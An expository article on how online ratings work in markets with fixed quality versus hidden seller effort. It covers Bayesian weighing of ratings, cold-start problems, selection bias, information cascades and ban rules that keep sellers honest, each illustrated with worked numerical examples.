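# Reputation Systems When Quality Is Fixed: Informing Buyers Versus Disciplining Sellers

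## Hidden quality, hidden effort and the two roles of reputation

A reputation system collects reports from a seller's past customers and shows them to prospective buyers. Amazon's star ratings and eBay's feedback scores are examples. Such systems matter most to buyers who have never dealt with the seller, and on a large marketplace that is most buyers. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003), a survey of the early research, cites a five-month sample of eBay trade in which 89% of buyer-seller pairs did business only once.

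How the reports help depends on why some sellers serve buyers badly. A seller may have a poor product or little skill, and so disappoint buyers however hard he tries. Or he may be capable of good service but not make the effort. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard. Reputation works against adverse selection by informing buyers and against moral hazard by disciplining sellers, and the same ratings can do either job.

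### Lemons and broken promises

The standard account of adverse selection comes from George Akerlof's 1970 article "The Market for 'Lemons'", whose title uses American slang for bad used cars. Suppose, with invented prices, that a market holds equal numbers of good, middling and bad cars. Buyers would pay $9,000 for a car they knew to be good, $6,000 for a middling one and $3,000 for a bad one, and each owner would sell for $1,000 less. Every car should therefore sell. But only the owners know which car is which, so buyers will offer at most the average value, $6,000. Owners of good cars want at least $8,000, so they withdraw. Buyers foresee this and will offer at most $4,500, the average value of the remaining cars. Owners of middling cars want at least $5,000, so they withdraw too, and only the bad cars sell.

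Adverse selection arises when sellers differ in a quality that buyers cannot see before they buy, so bad sellers can crowd out good ones. A seller's fixed, hidden characteristic is called his type. Jurca (2007) points out in *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems* that real used-car markets survive because buyers take a test drive, read the service history or pay a workshop to inspect the car. Most of these remedies disappear online, where a buyer in California is unlikely to fly to Boston to inspect a bicycle. Yet eBay cleared more than $14 billion of auctions in the first quarter of 2007, a success that observers mostly attribute to its feedback scores.

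Moral hazard can arise even when all sellers are the same. In an example from Dellarocas's survey, a seller can supply either a low-quality product, which costs him nothing and is worth 1 to a buyer, or a high-quality one, which costs him 1 and is worth 3. He promises high quality but decides what to send only after he has been paid, when the low-quality product is always more profitable. Buyers expect this and bid 1, so he makes a profit of 1. If he could bind himself to his promise, he could sell the high-quality product for 3 and make 2. The problem arises even though buyers know everything about him, because he can choose, unseen, to make less effort once a buyer has committed.

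Economists call adverse selection or moral hazard "pure" when a market has only one of the two problems. Under pure adverse selection, each seller's quality is fixed. Under pure moral hazard, everyone knows that sellers are equally able, and they differ only in the effort they choose. Dellarocas (2005) studied the second case in *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*.

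Both problems can also arise in a single transaction. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) gives the example of a company hiring consultants. The company may doubt their skill, or it may have checked their skill and still doubt that they will work hard once hired. A contract can sometimes address either doubt, for example by paying only for adequate work or by adding a bonus if the consultants turn out to be highly skilled. When such a contract is impossible or too expensive to write, the company relies on what it believes about the consultants, which is their reputation.

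### Two roles

Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, match a role of reputation to each problem. Reputation has a signalling role where providers differ in quality but each treats all his clients alike. Their example is a market for web services, programs that answer requests over the internet. Some services are better than others because their providers have different hardware and algorithms, but each service handles every request with the same program. Some clients will still get worse results than others, but these differences are random and the provider does not choose them. Past reports therefore give the next client a statistical estimate of what to expect, which she can use to pick a provider.

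The sanctioning role applies to trades in which the provider must attend to each client separately, such as barbering. Each shave takes time to do carefully, and the client will pay in any case, so the barber gains by doing a quick, sloppy job and moving on to the next customer. A reputation system can deter him if a bad report would lose him more in future business than he gains by hurrying.

Jurca calls the signalling role descriptive and the sanctioning role normative. The difference matters in practice to buyers, because signalling requires only that they can read the record, whereas sanctioning requires them to act on it in a particular way. A buyer who avoids a bad web service is acting in her own interest. A client who avoids a barber because he gave someone else a sloppy shave may gain little, since he is as able as any other barber and might serve her well. But if clients never stayed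 away, barbers would have no reason to fear a bad report.

Both roles are far older than the internet. Jurca begins with a letter from Khalluf ben Musa, a merchant in eleventh-century Palermo, to his partner in Alexandria, Yeshua ben Ismail. Yeshua had let Khalluf's goods sit unsold year after year, and Khalluf regrets ignoring the gossip about Yeshua, which could have informed him before they became partners. Later in the letter he explains that he sold Yeshua's pepper in a slump, at 133, just before the ships were due to sail, because he feared that waiting longer would bring suspicion on himself. New buyers then arrived and Khalluf got 140 or more for his own pepper, but he put that sale into the partnership too, even though he was about to end the partnership. Jurca's explanation is that other merchants would hear of it and trust him more. Gossip therefore also gave Khalluf a reason to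 deal fairly as a seller, since it could damage his reputation or improve it.

### What a seller's buyers have in common

Jurca and Faltings write that clients of a web service are treated equally, in that their experiences follow the same probability distribution. The experiences themselves can differ. If θ is the seller's type and a buyer's signal is what she privately experiences, then quality is common in the sense that, given θ, each buyer's signal is an independent draw from the same distribution, f(signal | θ).

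Suppose that half of all web services are good and fail on 10% of requests, while the other half are bad and fail on 40%. A client who knows nothing about a particular service should expect her request to fail with probability 25%. If she hears that someone else's request to that service failed, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, raises her estimate to 34%. If she hears that it succeeded, her estimate drops to 22%. The other client's result is informative because both requests depend on the same unknown quality, not because one result causes the other. A client who already knew the service was bad would learn nothing from the report, and her estimate would stay at 40%.

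An operator can also use this link between one buyer's experience and another's to set payments so that an honest report earns a buyer the most.

The experiences of a barber's clients need not be correlated. If all barbers are equally skilled and each decides separately how hard to work on each client, one client's sloppy shave may carry no information about the next client's. Jurca and Faltings say only that the correlation may disappear, and they are right to be cautious, because the clients of a habitually lazy barber would have correlated experiences. They also allow for bad luck, since a client who moves suddenly can be cut despite the barber's best effort. Ratings in both markets will therefore be a mixture of good and bad, and a reader cannot tell from the mixture alone which market produced it. Nine good reports and one bad one could come from a web service that fails on a tenth of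 its requests or from a barber who makes little effort for a tenth of his clients.

The idea of common quality also assumes that buyers roughly agree about what is good. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis give the example of *Gigli*, a film with famously poor reviews. A finished film hardly changes, but some people would enjoy this one and most would not. They suggest that its reputation is the probability that a member of the audience enjoys it. This definition treats differences in taste as part of the random error. It works well enough when the next viewer resembles the earlier ones, but less well when she has unusual tastes.

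### A question to ask of any market

Ratings can usually deter poor service only if the seller could deliberately serve one buyer worse than the last. Otherwise, they can only inform buyers.

Buyers of the same digital camera may report different quality because of noise, but they all receive the identical model, as Witkowski (2012) points out in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*. A few will get a defective unit through chance, "not malice", as Jurca writes of the products that people review on Amazon. The shop that sells the camera, however, can choose how it behaves. It can ship late or pass off a returned unit as new, and a rating of the shop is a rating of that conduct.

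Hotels are harder to classify. Jurca's thesis uses a hotel to illustrate lasting qualities. A traveller who reads good reviews expects a good stay next week, because the management is unlikely to have cut costs and dismissed staff in the meantime. His article with Faltings, published the same year, lists hotels among the businesses that may be tempted to skimp and that a returning business traveller can keep honest by threatening not to come back. Both descriptions are fair. The location and the thickness of the walls are the same for every guest, but the cleaning and the front-desk service depend on the staff's daily decisions, and a clerk can easily give the worst room to the guest who seems least likely to return.

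A seller of used goods on eBay is paid before he posts the parcel, so he can send the item as described, send something worse, or send nothing. Witkowski and Jurca both treat eBay as a sanctioning case for this reason. Jurca adds that eBay ratings reflect whether the seller delivered what he described, not how good the item was, so a seller of honestly described junk should have an excellent record. This treatment assumes that all eBay sellers are equally capable of honest dealing, which is probably false. Some people describe things carefully and pack them well by habit, and others never will. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, by Cabral and Hortaçsu, therefore models eBay with both adverse selection and moral hazard.

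Most markets involve both hidden quality and hidden effort. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis call models with both problems "more realistic" and give the example of a restaurant, where the meal depends on the chef's talent, which he cannot quickly change, and on whether he chose to buy fresh ingredients. Even the web service is a pure case only while its operator does not sort customers, for instance by sending some requests to slower machines. It is better to ask whether each aspect of a service is fixed or chosen by the seller than to ask this about the market as a whole.

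A seller can also change quality for all buyers at once. If a hotel chooses to dismiss half its cleaners in March, there is moral hazard, but all its April guests get the same reduced service. Each guest's report is therefore still evidence about the service the others received, though reports from February are now much less useful for predicting service in May.

### Where the terms come from

Jurca and Faltings cite Ko Kuwabara's 2003 working paper, "Decomposing Reputation Effects: Sanctioning or Signaling?", for the two roles of reputation. Kuwabara later preferred the phrase "reputational enforcement" in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (2015). He set it beside enforcement by contract and by repeated dealings between the same two people, which places it close to sanctioning.

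Economists had been using the word "reputation" for both things. Dellarocas's survey, from the same year as the working paper, gives the definition then usual in game theory: reputation arises when players are unsure of another player's type and learn about it from past outcomes. On a strict reading, a market of sellers whom everyone knows to be identical has no reputations, even if fear of bad ratings governs the sellers' conduct. In *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes, Cabral (2005) separates a Bayesian mechanism, in which buyers revise their beliefs about what a seller is, from a bootstrap mechanism, in which buyers and seller deal with each other repeatedly and buyers can punish bad conduct by withdrawing. The bootstrap mechanism sustains itself. Buyers pay for high quality because they expect it, and the seller supplies it because they would otherwise stop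 paying. Cabral proposed keeping "reputation" for the Bayesian case, where people believe a seller "to be something", and using "trust" for the other, where they expect him "to do something". Three years later, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis still put both under the heading of reputation, though they acknowledged that including buyers' learning was a somewhat idiosyncratic choice, since the formal literatures had developed largely separately.

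Cabral also warns that his two mechanisms do not match adverse selection and moral hazard exactly. Bayesian models typically have hidden types and bootstrap models typically have hidden effort, but there are exceptions in both directions. An important one is a seller who chooses to work hard so that buyers will take him for a better type than he is. The same ratings then inform buyers and discipline the seller. The two roles are therefore best thought of as functions of a record, and some records serve both.

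"Signalling" is the most likely of these words to mislead, because economists already used it for something else. In the theory that Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, a signal is a costly step that an informed party takes to set himself apart, and it works because a worse seller would not find it worth copying. A warranty is the textbook example, since it costs the owner of a sound car little and the owner of a lemon a great deal. In the signalling role of reputation, buyers supply the information instead, and their reports would reveal the seller's quality just as well if he did nothing to set himself apart.

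The two kinds of signalling can occur on one website. Taobao, the Chinese marketplace, let sellers reward buyers for leaving feedback. In *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, Li, Tadelis and Zhou found that items with such rewards had sales nearly 30% higher and came from better sellers. The offer of a reward is a signal in Spence's sense, since a seller with poor goods has little reason to pay for truthful reports about them. The feedback buyers then leave is signalling in Jurca and Faltings's sense.

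## Theory: how ratings reveal a quality that does not change

A buyer usually sees several ratings of a seller, some good and some bad, and has to decide what they imply about the seller's quality. If that quality is fixed and the seller treats every buyer alike, Bayes' rule gives an exact answer.

### Weighing a record

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses a simple example with two equally likely types of product, H (high quality) and L (low quality). A buyer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the product is H and 0.45 if it is L. Buyers of the same product have different experiences only because of independent random errors. The paper is about paying buyers to report honestly, but its example can also explain how buyers learn from honest reports. It applies equally well to sellers whose type is fixed.

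A buyer's prior is the probability she gives to H before she sees any ratings, here 0.5, and her posterior is the probability she gives to it afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of H divided by the probability of L, so the prior odds are 1. H sellers get good ratings 0.85/0.45 = 17/9 times as often as L sellers do, so a good rating multiplies the odds by 17/9, or about 1.9. They get bad ratings only 0.15/0.55 = 3/11 times as often, so a bad rating multiplies the odds by 3/11, or about 0.27. Because the errors are independent, each further rating multiplies the odds again by one of these two numbers:

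posterior odds = prior odds × (17/9)^good × (3/11)^bad

"Good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad ratings. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability. One good rating gives odds of 17/9 and a probability of 17/26, or about 0.65. One bad rating gives a probability of 3/14, or about 0.21.

| Ratings | Probability that the seller is H | Chance that the next buyer has a good experience |
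|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 65% |
| 1 good | 0.65 | 71% |
| 1 bad | 0.21 | 54% |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.92 | 82% |
| 7 good, 3 bad | 0.64 | 70% |
| 6 good, 4 bad | 0.20 | 53% |

A seller with eight good ratings out of ten is very probably H and one with six out of ten is probably L, although a shopper might see little difference between the two records. One bad rating slightly outweighs two good ones, since the three together leave the odds that a seller is H at 0.97, just below the odds with no ratings. This is because bad experiences are nearly four times as common with L sellers as with H sellers, whereas good experiences are less than twice as common with H sellers as with L sellers. A record therefore counts in a seller's favour only if more than about 67% of the ratings are good.

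Bad ratings carry more weight than good ones in markets where most transactions go well, because they are rarer there and separate the types more sharply. This doesn't hold in every market. If H sellers satisfied only 55% of their buyers and L sellers 15%, one good rating would outweigh two bad ones.

The effect of a rating also depends on the buyer's prior. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis list how uncertain buyers are about a seller among the factors that determine how well reputation works. In the example, a single bad rating lowers a buyer's belief from 0.5 to 0.21, but it would lower a belief of 0.95 only to 0.84.

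### How much history to keep

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so only the numbers of good and bad ratings matter. Two sellers with eight good ratings and two bad ones have the same posterior, whether the bad ratings came first or last. Statisticians call these counts sufficient, meaning that nothing else in the record would change the buyer's conclusion. This result depends on fixed quality. If sellers could choose to stop making an effort, a run of recent bad ratings could be strong evidence that one had done so.

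It also follows that a marketplace should keep every rating. If a seller has 32 good ratings and 8 bad ones, with 4 of the bad ones among his last ten, his full record gives odds of about 21,000 to 1 that he is H. A website that displayed only his last ten ratings would lead buyers to put the probability that he is H at 0.20. When the seller can vary his effort, however, a shorter record can be better.

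Old ratings lose value if quality drifts. Cabral considers a seller whose type changes with a small probability in each period. Suppose the probability is 5% between one rating and the next. A buyer who was certain that the seller was H at the last rating can be only 95% sure at the next, however long his record. If his next three ratings are all bad, her estimate of the probability that he is H falls to 23%. If types never changed, three bad ratings after forty good ones would leave her practically certain that he was H. The right weight for an old rating therefore depends on how often sellers change. A marketplace could estimate this for restaurants or electricians, but a buyer can only guess.

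Putting the newest ratings first is a cruder way to favour them, and it makes negative reviews persist, as the full title of *Social Learning with Limited Attention* (2024) states. Suppose that buyers read only the latest rating, and that 60% of them buy if it is good but only 20% if it is bad. A good rating then stays on top for fewer than two visitors on average before a new one replaces it, while a bad rating stays for five. About 35% of visitors to an H seller, who disappoints 15% of his buyers, would see a bad rating.

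Ratings reveal a seller's type quickly in the running example. After ten ratings, 5% of H sellers would look more likely to be L, and 10% of L sellers would look more likely to be H. After 25 ratings, these errors would fall to about 1% and 2%. Real markets may not be much slower. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a learning model to eBay's own records and found that 25 transactions were enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time, even though buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one.

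### What changes when nobody changes

Suppose that a good experience is worth $100 and a bad one nothing. Buyers who compete for a seller's product will pay its expected value, as they do in Cabral's version of this model. They pay $65 to a seller with no ratings, $82 to one with eight good ratings and two bad, and $53 to one with six good and four bad. As ratings accumulate, prices approach $85 for every H seller and $45 for every L seller, even though no seller's behavior changes.

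Higher prices for good sellers mainly transfer money to them from bad sellers. The market becomes more efficient only when ratings also change who trades with whom. Suppose it costs any seller $52 to serve a buyer. L sellers should then not trade, because their product is worth only $45 on average. Without ratings they trade anyway, because buyers can't tell them from H sellers and pay everyone $65. With ratings, each L seller's price eventually falls below $52, and he leaves. Where prices are fixed, buyers instead move to the sellers with the best records. If every buyer found an H seller, 85% of experiences would be good instead of 65%.

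The same process removes some good sellers. About 6% of H sellers get at least two bad ratings among their first three, after which buyers will pay at most $50, less than the seller's cost. Over the life of the market, about one H seller in ten would at some point have a record poor enough to push his price below $52. If he stops selling then, he gets no more ratings, so the mistake is permanent. Buyers also never become certain about an L seller who stops after a poor record, but that does no harm.

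A seller who knows he is good has a reason to keep selling at a loss, because he can expect better ratings to restore his price. But many new sellers do not know how good they are, and others cannot afford to wait.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, prove a general version of this result. In their model a product has a fixed quality, high or low, and a fixed price, and buyers differ in how much they like its visible features. If the buyers who like those features most would buy the product even when certain that its quality was low, purchases never stop and buyers eventually learn the truth. If even those buyers would refuse, there is a positive probability that a run of bad reviews ends all purchases, so that no new reviews arrive to correct buyers' beliefs.

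### Sellers whom nobody has rated

A newcomer in the running example can sell at $65, so he soon collects ratings. But if prices were fixed and every seller charged $60, a buyer would always prefer the seller with eight good ratings out of ten, who offers an expected $82 of value, to a newcomer who offers $65. The newcomer would get no buyers, so he would never collect the ratings he needs to attract them. Economists and engineers call this the cold-start problem.

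Vellodi (2026), in *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry*, models firms that pay a fixed cost to enter, do not know their own quality, and can each serve only a limited number of customers. All charge the same price. Customers who use ratings go only to firms above some threshold, and those firms sell out. Firms below it depend on the few customers who choose at random. If the aim is to encourage entry, most reviews therefore go to the wrong firms. Firms that already sell out get most of the reviews but can only lose from another one, while firms below the threshold have little to lose and might gain a great deal.

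Vellodi's remedy is to stop adding reviews to a firm's rating once the rating reaches a certain level. The firm then has a kind of tenure and sells out for as long as it stays in the market. Newcomers get no extra customers at the start, since buyers who use ratings visit only tenured firms, but the prospect of tenure attracts more firms into the market by making success worth more. Fewer customers then go unserved, and Vellodi proves that within a broad class of policies this gain outweighs the harm to customers from low-quality firms that get tenure by luck and keep it.

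Discarding reviews seems to conflict with the rule that every rating is useful when quality is fixed, and Vellodi agrees that old reviews are as informative as new ones in this model. The only argument for discarding them is their effect on entry, and it requires fixed prices. When Vellodi lets prices adjust, full transparency is best again. Discarding reviews would therefore suit free phone apps or freelance platforms that regulate rates better than eBay auctions.

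A platform can also send customers to newcomers on purpose, which researchers call exploration. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) describes an app store that ranks advertisers partly by a quality score. The store gives new entrants a relatively high starting score so that they win some advertising auctions and it can find out how good they are. Among entrants who first bid in one particular week, 80% had at least 100 showings over the next six months and 20% had more than 1,000. In Bayesian terms, the starting score is a generous prior that later evidence corrects, though some customers see worse apps in the meantime.

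*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) simulates a reputation system for scientific papers and counts a paper as seen if it gets at least five reads within eight rounds. Without exploration, reads concentrated on the most visible papers, and an average paper had only a 5 to 9% chance of being seen, whether or not its author was new. Exploration raised this chance from 15% to 59% for one kind of newcomer but did not bring them recognition any sooner. Excellent newcomers, however, reached the middle of the ranking within 10 rounds instead of 14. Starting newcomers at the middle instead shortened the climb for the better ones but changed final ranks by at most 0.07, so a generous start mainly affected how quickly people learned.

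*Anduin* (2026) proposes a reputation system for marketplaces in which AI agents buy services. It calculates personalized provider ratings for each buyer from the payments of other buyers who have used the same providers as that buyer. The design leaves a new provider unrated until one of those other buyers tries it.

Newcomers can also attract buyers by charging less at first, to compensate them for the risk. But bad sellers can do the same. *Harvesting Ratings* models low-quality entrants who offer low prices to collect good ratings that they can profit from later. This inflates ratings and makes them less informative, which worsens the cold-start problem for entrants with good products. The paper's suggestions include displaying the price each rater paid and discouraging very deep discounts by new sellers. It also warns that making it too easy to leave a rating would bring in more ratings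 but less informative ones.

When sellers can easily change their names, genuine newcomers get lower prices. In a model by Cabral, each seller has a fixed type and trades for two periods, and a seller whose first sale fails comes back under a new name. With the numbers of the running example, a buyer who meets an unknown name should put the probability of H at 0.43 instead of 0.5, because L sellers discard their names more often. She will pay $62, which is $3 less than if names were permanent, so genuine newcomers lose money because of other sellers' failures. But a seller with one bad rating would get only $54 under his old name, so he still gains by changing it.

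### Reviewers are not a random sample

The formula for combining ratings assumes that each rating is an independent draw with the same chances. But people buy things they expect to like. Acemoglu and colleagues call the result the selection effect, and show how strong it can be with the example of a free, low-quality product. Buyers' tastes for its visible features are spread evenly from −1 to 1, high quality would add 1 to everyone's satisfaction, and a buyer leaves a "like" if her satisfaction is at least zero. If everyone believes that the quality is high, everyone buys the product and half of them like it. If everyone correctly believes that it is low, only people with positive tastes buy it, and all of them like it. The share of likes therefore depends on what buyers believed beforehand, even though the quality is the same.

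A buyer can correct for this if she sees all past reviews and purchase decisions in order. From the early reviews she can work out what later buyers believed, and so what sort of person would have bought at each point. The order of the reviews matters even though quality is fixed, because a like from a buyer who expected little means something different from a like from one who expected a lot. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that buyers who reason this way always learn the truth as long as purchases never stop, and that their remaining doubt shrinks exponentially. Real shoppers surely do no such calculation, so the theorem shows only what the record would allow them to work out.

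Most websites display summaries of ratings, and even a perfect reasoner can fail to learn a product's quality from them. Suppose, as in one of the paper's examples, that half of all potential buyers are enthusiasts and half are sceptics. Enthusiasts like the product about three times in four, whatever its quality. Sceptics like it half the time if its quality is high and a quarter of the time if it is low, and they buy it only when they are nearly sure that its quality is high. A good product that everyone trusts will then get 62.5% likes, while a bad product that only enthusiasts buy will get 75%. A buyer who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether the product is good.

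Reporting likes as a share of all potential customers, including those who looked and did not buy, solves the problem in this example. The bad product that only enthusiasts buy now scores 37.5%, and the good product that everyone trusts still scores 62.5%. Websites have data on how many visitors leave without buying, so they could easily report this figure, though on a real website many visitors leave for reasons unrelated to quality.

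Buyers sometimes learn faster from a summary of reviews than from the full history. This happens when greater trust in a product leads to a larger share of favourable reviews. Buyers using a summary have to tell a good product that people trust from a bad one that people distrust, and distrust then makes the two easier to separate by lowering the bad product's score. When greater trust leads to a smaller share of favourable reviews, as in the example of likes among reviewers, buyers learn faster from the full history.

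Buyers learn faster from the full breakdown of one-star to five-star ratings than from the average, provided that people rate the same way under both. Adding options to the rating form can slow learning because it changes how people rate. In one of the paper's examples, buyers learn more slowly from a three-point scale than from a like or dislike.

Even without selection, an average rating mixes a product's quality with how well it suited the people who rated it, and the more widely tastes vary, the less each rating reveals about quality. When buyers choose products they expect to like, the average is also too high. Chen, Li and Talluri (2019), in *Reviews and Self-selection Bias with Operational Implications*, show that this upward bias is larger for niche products. For example, a fantasy novel might appeal to 90% of the genre's fans, who make up a tenth of the public, but only 30% of other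 readers. If only fans buy it, 90% of its reviews will be favourable, although a reader picked at random would have a 36% chance of enjoying it. Amazon separates a book's reviews by readers' interests, showing, for example, what readers of economics and readers of climate science each thought of a book on both subjects. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a breakdown always speeds up learning.

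Selection also occurs when a website chooses which ratings to display. Suppose it shows every good rating of the sellers in the running example but hides some of the bad ones. A buyer who thinks she is seeing every rating will still learn the truth eventually if the website shows more than about 40% of the bad ratings. If it shows only a third, 71% of an L seller's visible ratings will be good. This is above the 67% threshold that separates H from L, so the more ratings she reads, the more confident she will be that he is H. A buyer who knows that the website shows only a third of the bad ratings can count each visible one three times to recover the true proportions.

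Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, studies this kind of correction in a more general setting, where people see a selected sample of earlier people's decisions. If they know how the selection works, they can weight the sample to undo it, and a missing record can itself be informative. But Zhao proves that arbitrarily small errors about the selection rule can make learning fail permanently, even when people who knew the rule exactly would learn successfully. Few platforms publish their full rules for displaying reviews, so buyers would find it hard to know them with the accuracy that learning can require.

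### Copying other buyers

All of this assumes that buyers can see how satisfied earlier buyers were, but sometimes they see only who bought. For example, a passer-by can see a queue outside a restaurant but not whether people enjoyed their meals.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains why the difference matters. In its basic model, an option is either good or bad, and each person gets a private hint about which it is before deciding whether to adopt it. Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob sees her choice. If his hint agrees with it, he does the same, and if it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol, who goes third, should adopt whatever her own hint is, because Ann's hint was certainly favourable and Bob's probably was. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her hint,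 so everyone after her is in the same position and adopts too. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their private hints.

Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time. People who could see only one another's choices would settle on the wrong option about 25% of the time, hardly better than the 30% error rate of someone who followed only her own hint, because the information in the hints would stop reaching people who choose later. If they could see one another's hints, the error rate would shrink towards zero as the number of people grew. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a case in which quality is fixed, where patients on a transplant list refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them have refused them.

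Cascades are fragile because they rest on the evidence of a few early choices. A small amount of new public information can break one, and reviews supply such information. Reviewers do not herd in the same way as buyers because, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, a reviewer reports her own experience, which does not depend on what she believed before she bought. In their model, buyers can still copy one another's refusal to buy, but not one another's reviews.

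The price affects how easily a cascade starts. *Endogenous Quality in Social Learning* (Lukyanov, Shamruk and Logina, 2025) studies a market with a fixed posted price in which outsiders see only purchases. The seller in the model chooses his quality, but the buyers' side applies equally well to a quality that never changes. Suppose a product is worth $100 if good and nothing if bad, its price is $40, and each buyer gets a hint that is right 75% of the time. If buyers' shared estimate of the chance that the product is good rises above 67%, everyone buys, even those with unfavourable hints. If it falls below 18%, nobody buys. A purchase reveals information only between these levels, where it triples the odds that the product is good.

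Lukyanov and colleagues examine two remedies. The first is to publish outcomes as well as purchases, which makes each purchase better evidence. The second is to let the price change. When the shared estimate is 75%, buyers ignore their hints at a price of $40. At $55, buyers with unfavourable hints stay away, so later buyers can learn from who bought and who did not. In the model, a sufficiently patient seller chooses prices that keep buyers' decisions informative, although he could sell to everyone today by charging less.

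## Theory: how ratings discipline a seller who can vary quality

A seller who can choose how well to serve each buyer will make an effort only if slacking would cost him more in future profits than it saves him now.

### The price of a threat

This model uses invented numbers for illustration. A man cleans gutters for one client in each period, and she pays him in advance. She will pay 1 if she expects a proper cleaning and nothing if she expects him to do no work. A proper cleaning costs him 0.4 in time and effort. She can't see her gutters from the ground, so she gives him a bad rating if they overflow in the next heavy rain. They overflow 15% of the time after a proper cleaning and 55% of the time after none. All gutter cleaners are equally able, and everyone knows it. Clients rate honestly, though honest ratings are harder to obtain here than where quality is fixed. After a bad rating,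 the marketplace permanently bans him with probability x.

The seller values future profits less than present ones, because he would rather have money sooner and because he may leave the trade. Suppose his discount factor is 0.95, meaning that a profit in the next period is worth 0.95 of the same profit now. Let V be the value to him of staying in the market, with future profits discounted by this factor.

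If he skips the cleaning, he saves 0.4 but raises the chance of a bad rating by 0.40. A bad rating costs him V with probability x, one period later. So he will clean properly only if

0.4 ≤ 0.95 × 0.40 × x × V

The marketplace should choose the smallest x that meets this condition, since every ban falls on a man who did his job. Then x × V is 0.4/0.38, or about 1.05. V consists of this period's profit, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, plus the discounted value of still being in the market in the next:

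V = 0.6 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.15x) × V

Substituting for x × V gives V = 0.6 + 0.95V − 0.15, so V is 9 and x is about 0.117.

A value of 9 is equivalent to a steady profit of 0.45 per period. If the seller could guarantee a proper cleaning, nobody would need to threaten him and he would make 0.60. He makes 0.15 less because the marketplace also punishes him for bad ratings he gets after cleaning properly. Although he never skips a cleaning, the marketplace bans him after 57 jobs on average.

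A harsher rule would also keep him honest, but he would earn less. If every bad rating led to a ban, he would last about seven jobs and earn the equivalent of 0.16 per period. A rule with x at 0.05 would be too weak to stop him from skipping the cleaning. Clients would foresee this, so nobody would hire him.

The threat also works only if the seller's profit margin is large enough. In this example, he could cover his costs at a price of 0.40, but no rule could keep him honest below about 0.60 because he would have too little to lose.

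### Punishing a seller whom nobody doubts

Suppose a client sees that the gutter cleaner has just had a bad rating. She knows he did the job properly, because the threat of a ban made it worthwhile, so she can attribute the overflow to the weather. Under Bayes' rule, her opinion of him doesn't change, because there is only one type of seller. With sellers of fixed quality, a bad rating lowers the price because buyers think worse of the seller. Here, buyers think no worse of him, but he must be penalized anyway, because if everyone assumed he had done his best and forgave bad ratings, he would have no reason to do his best.

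Dellarocas compares this with Green and Porter's theory of cartels. When the market price is low, firms in a secret cartel cannot tell whether a member has cheated or demand has fallen. They respond with a price war even if they are confident that nobody cheated, because if they didn't, somebody would have a reason to cheat.

On a website that never bans anyone, buyers have to do the punishing, although they may gain little by it. In theory, their expectations can lead them to punish anyway. If clients expect a cleaner with a bad rating to skip every job from then on, they will pay him nothing, and he will have no reason to clean. Each side is then responding sensibly to the other. Jurca describes a rule of this kind with two states. A seller starts in good standing, each bad rating moves him to bad standing with some probability, and once there he never returns to good standing.

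Such expectations are fragile, because both the cleaner and his next client would gain by agreeing to ignore the bad rating. The expectation that no cleaner ever does the job is also self-fulfilling, and it leads to no trade. A marketplace can make the useful expectations more likely by publishing the rule and applying it mechanically.

Jurca calculates expulsion probabilities for a seller who auctions CDs and can send a new disc, a second-hand one or nothing, at a cost of $9, $6 or $0. A disc that plays well is worth $13 to the buyer and one that skips is worth $2. New discs play well on 95% of machines and second-hand ones on 60%, the post loses 1% of parcels, and buyers occasionally submit the wrong rating by accident. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best rule expels the seller with probability 42% after a report that nothing arrived and 38% after a report that the disc skips. Under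 this rule the seller always sends new discs, but he is still expelled after about 33 sales on average. He makes $2.61 per sale, against $3.32 if he could commit to sending new discs.

Jurca admits that expulsion by lottery would look arbitrary to an honest seller and might make him doubt the marketplace. Jurca suggests letting expelled sellers return for a fee equal to the value of a fresh start, which is 9 for the gutter cleaner. Paying it would leave the cleaner no better off than staying banned, but his future clients would keep an honest cleaner and the fee would go to someone else, whereas under a ban that value would be lost.

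### Why a longer record does not help

The figure of 0.15 is one case of a general result in *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* and in the working paper behind it, Dellarocas's *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (2003). Dellarocas assumes a single long-lived seller who auctions one item per period to bidders who each buy only once. The seller chooses between high and low effort, and everyone knows what effort costs him and how often each choice leads to a bad outcome. Buyers honestly rate each outcome as good or bad, and the marketplace displays how many of the latest N ratings are bad.

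Let c be the cost of effort, α the chance of a bad rating with effort and β the chance without it. Even under the best rule, the seller's profit per period then falls short of the ideal by

c × α / (β − α)

With the gutter cleaner's numbers, the loss is 0.4 × 0.15/0.40 = 0.15. The loss disappears if effort always produces a good rating. It grows when unfair bad ratings are common or when effort makes little difference to the outcome.

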